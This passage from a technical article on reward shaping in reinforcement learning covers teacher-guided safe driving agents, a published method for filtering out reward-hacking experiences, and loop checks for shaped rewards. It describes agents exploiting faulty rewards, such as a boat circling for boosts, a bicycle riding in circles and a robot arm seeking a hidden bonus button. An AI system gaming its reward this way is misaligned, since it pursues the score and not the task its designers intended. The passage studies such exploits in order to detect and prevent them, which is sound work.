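where π_T is the teacher's policy. The weight β is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the car's safety cost puts pressure on a set limit and falls as the car gets safer. The cost counts gaps of less than 1.2 seconds to other cars. If the teacher gives an action a probability of 10%, the penalty is 2.3 points at β = 1 but only 0.23 at β = 0.1.

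The fading weight is meant to keep the teacher's level from limiting the learner, and the learner did score well above its teacher. In medium traffic, the learner scored 47.3 and the teacher 30.4, both with a crash rate of 1%. The teacher had trained in a simpler setting, where it was rewarded only for distance moved.

The learner outscored the teacher even without the shaping reward, reaching 47.2. The reward's main benefit was safety, since removing it raised the average cost from 0.11 to 0.19 and the crash rate from 1% to 2%. The larger improvements that Huang and colleagues report, such as 75% fewer crashes than a standard method for safe reinforcement learning, come from the whole system, in which the teacher also takes over the driving after a dangerous moment. They did not test whether changing β works better than keeping it fixed.

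This scheme also doesn't protect against a teacher's mistakes. It relies on the assumption that more weight on the teacher makes the learner safer, but by the end of training the learner's average cost was 0.11, less than half the teacher's 0.25. If the learner's cost got close to the limit at that stage, a larger β would pull the learner toward the teacher's higher-cost policy.

### Testing an experience before learning from it

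Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, control which experiences the learner may train on. The learner starts with data that contain no exploits and uses them to train a model that predicts the reward for each action. Whenever a later reward differs enough from the prediction, the learner runs a test:

1. It makes two copies of itself.
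2. It trains one copy on its stored experiences and the other on the same experiences plus the new one.
3. It lets both copies act in a simulation and scores them with its current reward model and value estimates.
4. It keeps the new experience if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

One test used a simulated robot arm with a hidden button that gives 50 points of reward once the arm has stayed in a small region for 15 frames. A copy of the learner trained on this experience heads for the button. The current reward model doesn't include the 50 points, so it scores that copy lower, and the learner discards the experience.

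Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the method performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward, while an ordinary learner exploited the faulty reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks. In nearly all the tests, the simulation was the real environment rather than a learned model of it.

Much of the protection seems to come from the clean starting data. A simpler learner that skipped the test and trained on the predictions of a frozen reward model did as well as the full method in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the frozen model had errors, and there the test was useful. With no clean data, the full method did no better than an ordinary learner.

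Opryshko and colleagues also tried replacing suspicious rewards with large penalties, but this worked less well than discarding the experience. The penalties stayed in the learner's stored data and discouraged both copies from trying the exploit, so the copies behaved alike and the test could no longer detect the problem.

If the scores are off by at most ε, accepting an experience provably lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. This limits the damage from one decision, but losses from many decisions could still add up.

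The method is poorly suited to preventing loops in a shaping reward. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent circled to collect boosts instead of finishing the course. If the starting data include rewards for boosts, the reward model learns to value them, and the looping policy passes the test. Reid's bonus would cause the same problem because the hunter receives it from the first episode. The reward model would also learn a mistaken teacher's penalties.

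A designer who adds a shaping reward has the advantage of knowing the environment reward, which the program can record separately. The test could then score both copies on environment reward alone, which should expose a looping policy. Opryshko and colleagues did not try this version, but a designer can make the comparison by hand.

### Checks for a shaped reward

Before training, a designer can add up r + F around short loops, such as a step out and back, a square of four moves, or a bump against a wall. If a loop of L steps has a discounted total of G, repeating it forever yields a return of G/(1 − γ^L), which the designer can compare with the return from finishing the task. In a small task with γ = 1 and no randomness, the Bellman–Ford algorithm can check loops of every length. It finds loops with a negative total weight in a network, so the designer gives each move a weight of −(r + F).

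The total needs to include r and the discount factor, because a positive total for F alone can be a false alarm, like the 0.5 points the hunter earned earlier for bumping into a wall. For a fixed potential, the right test is whether the discounted total of F over a loop of L steps equals (γ^L − 1)Φ(s), where s is the state in which the loop starts and ends.

Long loops can be exploited as well as short ones. Behboudian (2020), in a master's thesis also called *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's report that their bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The smallest circle is about 125 metres around, far too long to find by trying a few moves. A program can instead search recorded runs for moments when the learner returns to nearly the same state, and add up the rewards since its last visit. The designer should also compare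 the shaped return of every way an episode can end, including running out of time, since penalties can make an early exit attractive.

Plotting environment reward and shaping reward separately during training helps the designer spot problems. If shaping reward rises while environment reward stalls or falls, the learner is either exploiting the shaping reward or following a mistaken teacher. To tell which, the designer can repeat the run with an exact Q on a version of the task small enough to solve, and see whether the problem persists. If penalties instead shrink toward zero while environment reward levels off near the teacher's score, this suggests that the teacher is limiting the learner's performance.

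Separate records also help catch programming errors. If the potential is fixed and is zero at every ending, the discounted shaping reward over a whole episode must equal −Φ(s_0), whatever the learner does. Any other total means the program has a bug, such as a missing γ. Rescaling the summed reward during training needs particular care, because it can change the balance between the task's reward and the teacher's.

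After training, the designer should evaluate the final policy on environment reward alone, with random exploration switched off and no teacher taking over. (A learner with look-ahead advice still has to add Φ when it chooses an action.) The designer should then compare the score with those of the teacher's own policy and an unshaped learner given the same amount of training. If shaping adds only penalties, the best policy does at least as well as the teacher's top-rated moves, so a score below the teacher's usually means that training has not converged or the program has a bug. If the unshaped learner scores higher, the shaping reward has done more harm than good over that amount of training. The designer can then remove F and continue training. If environment reward starts to climb again, the shaping reward was probably holding the learner back.
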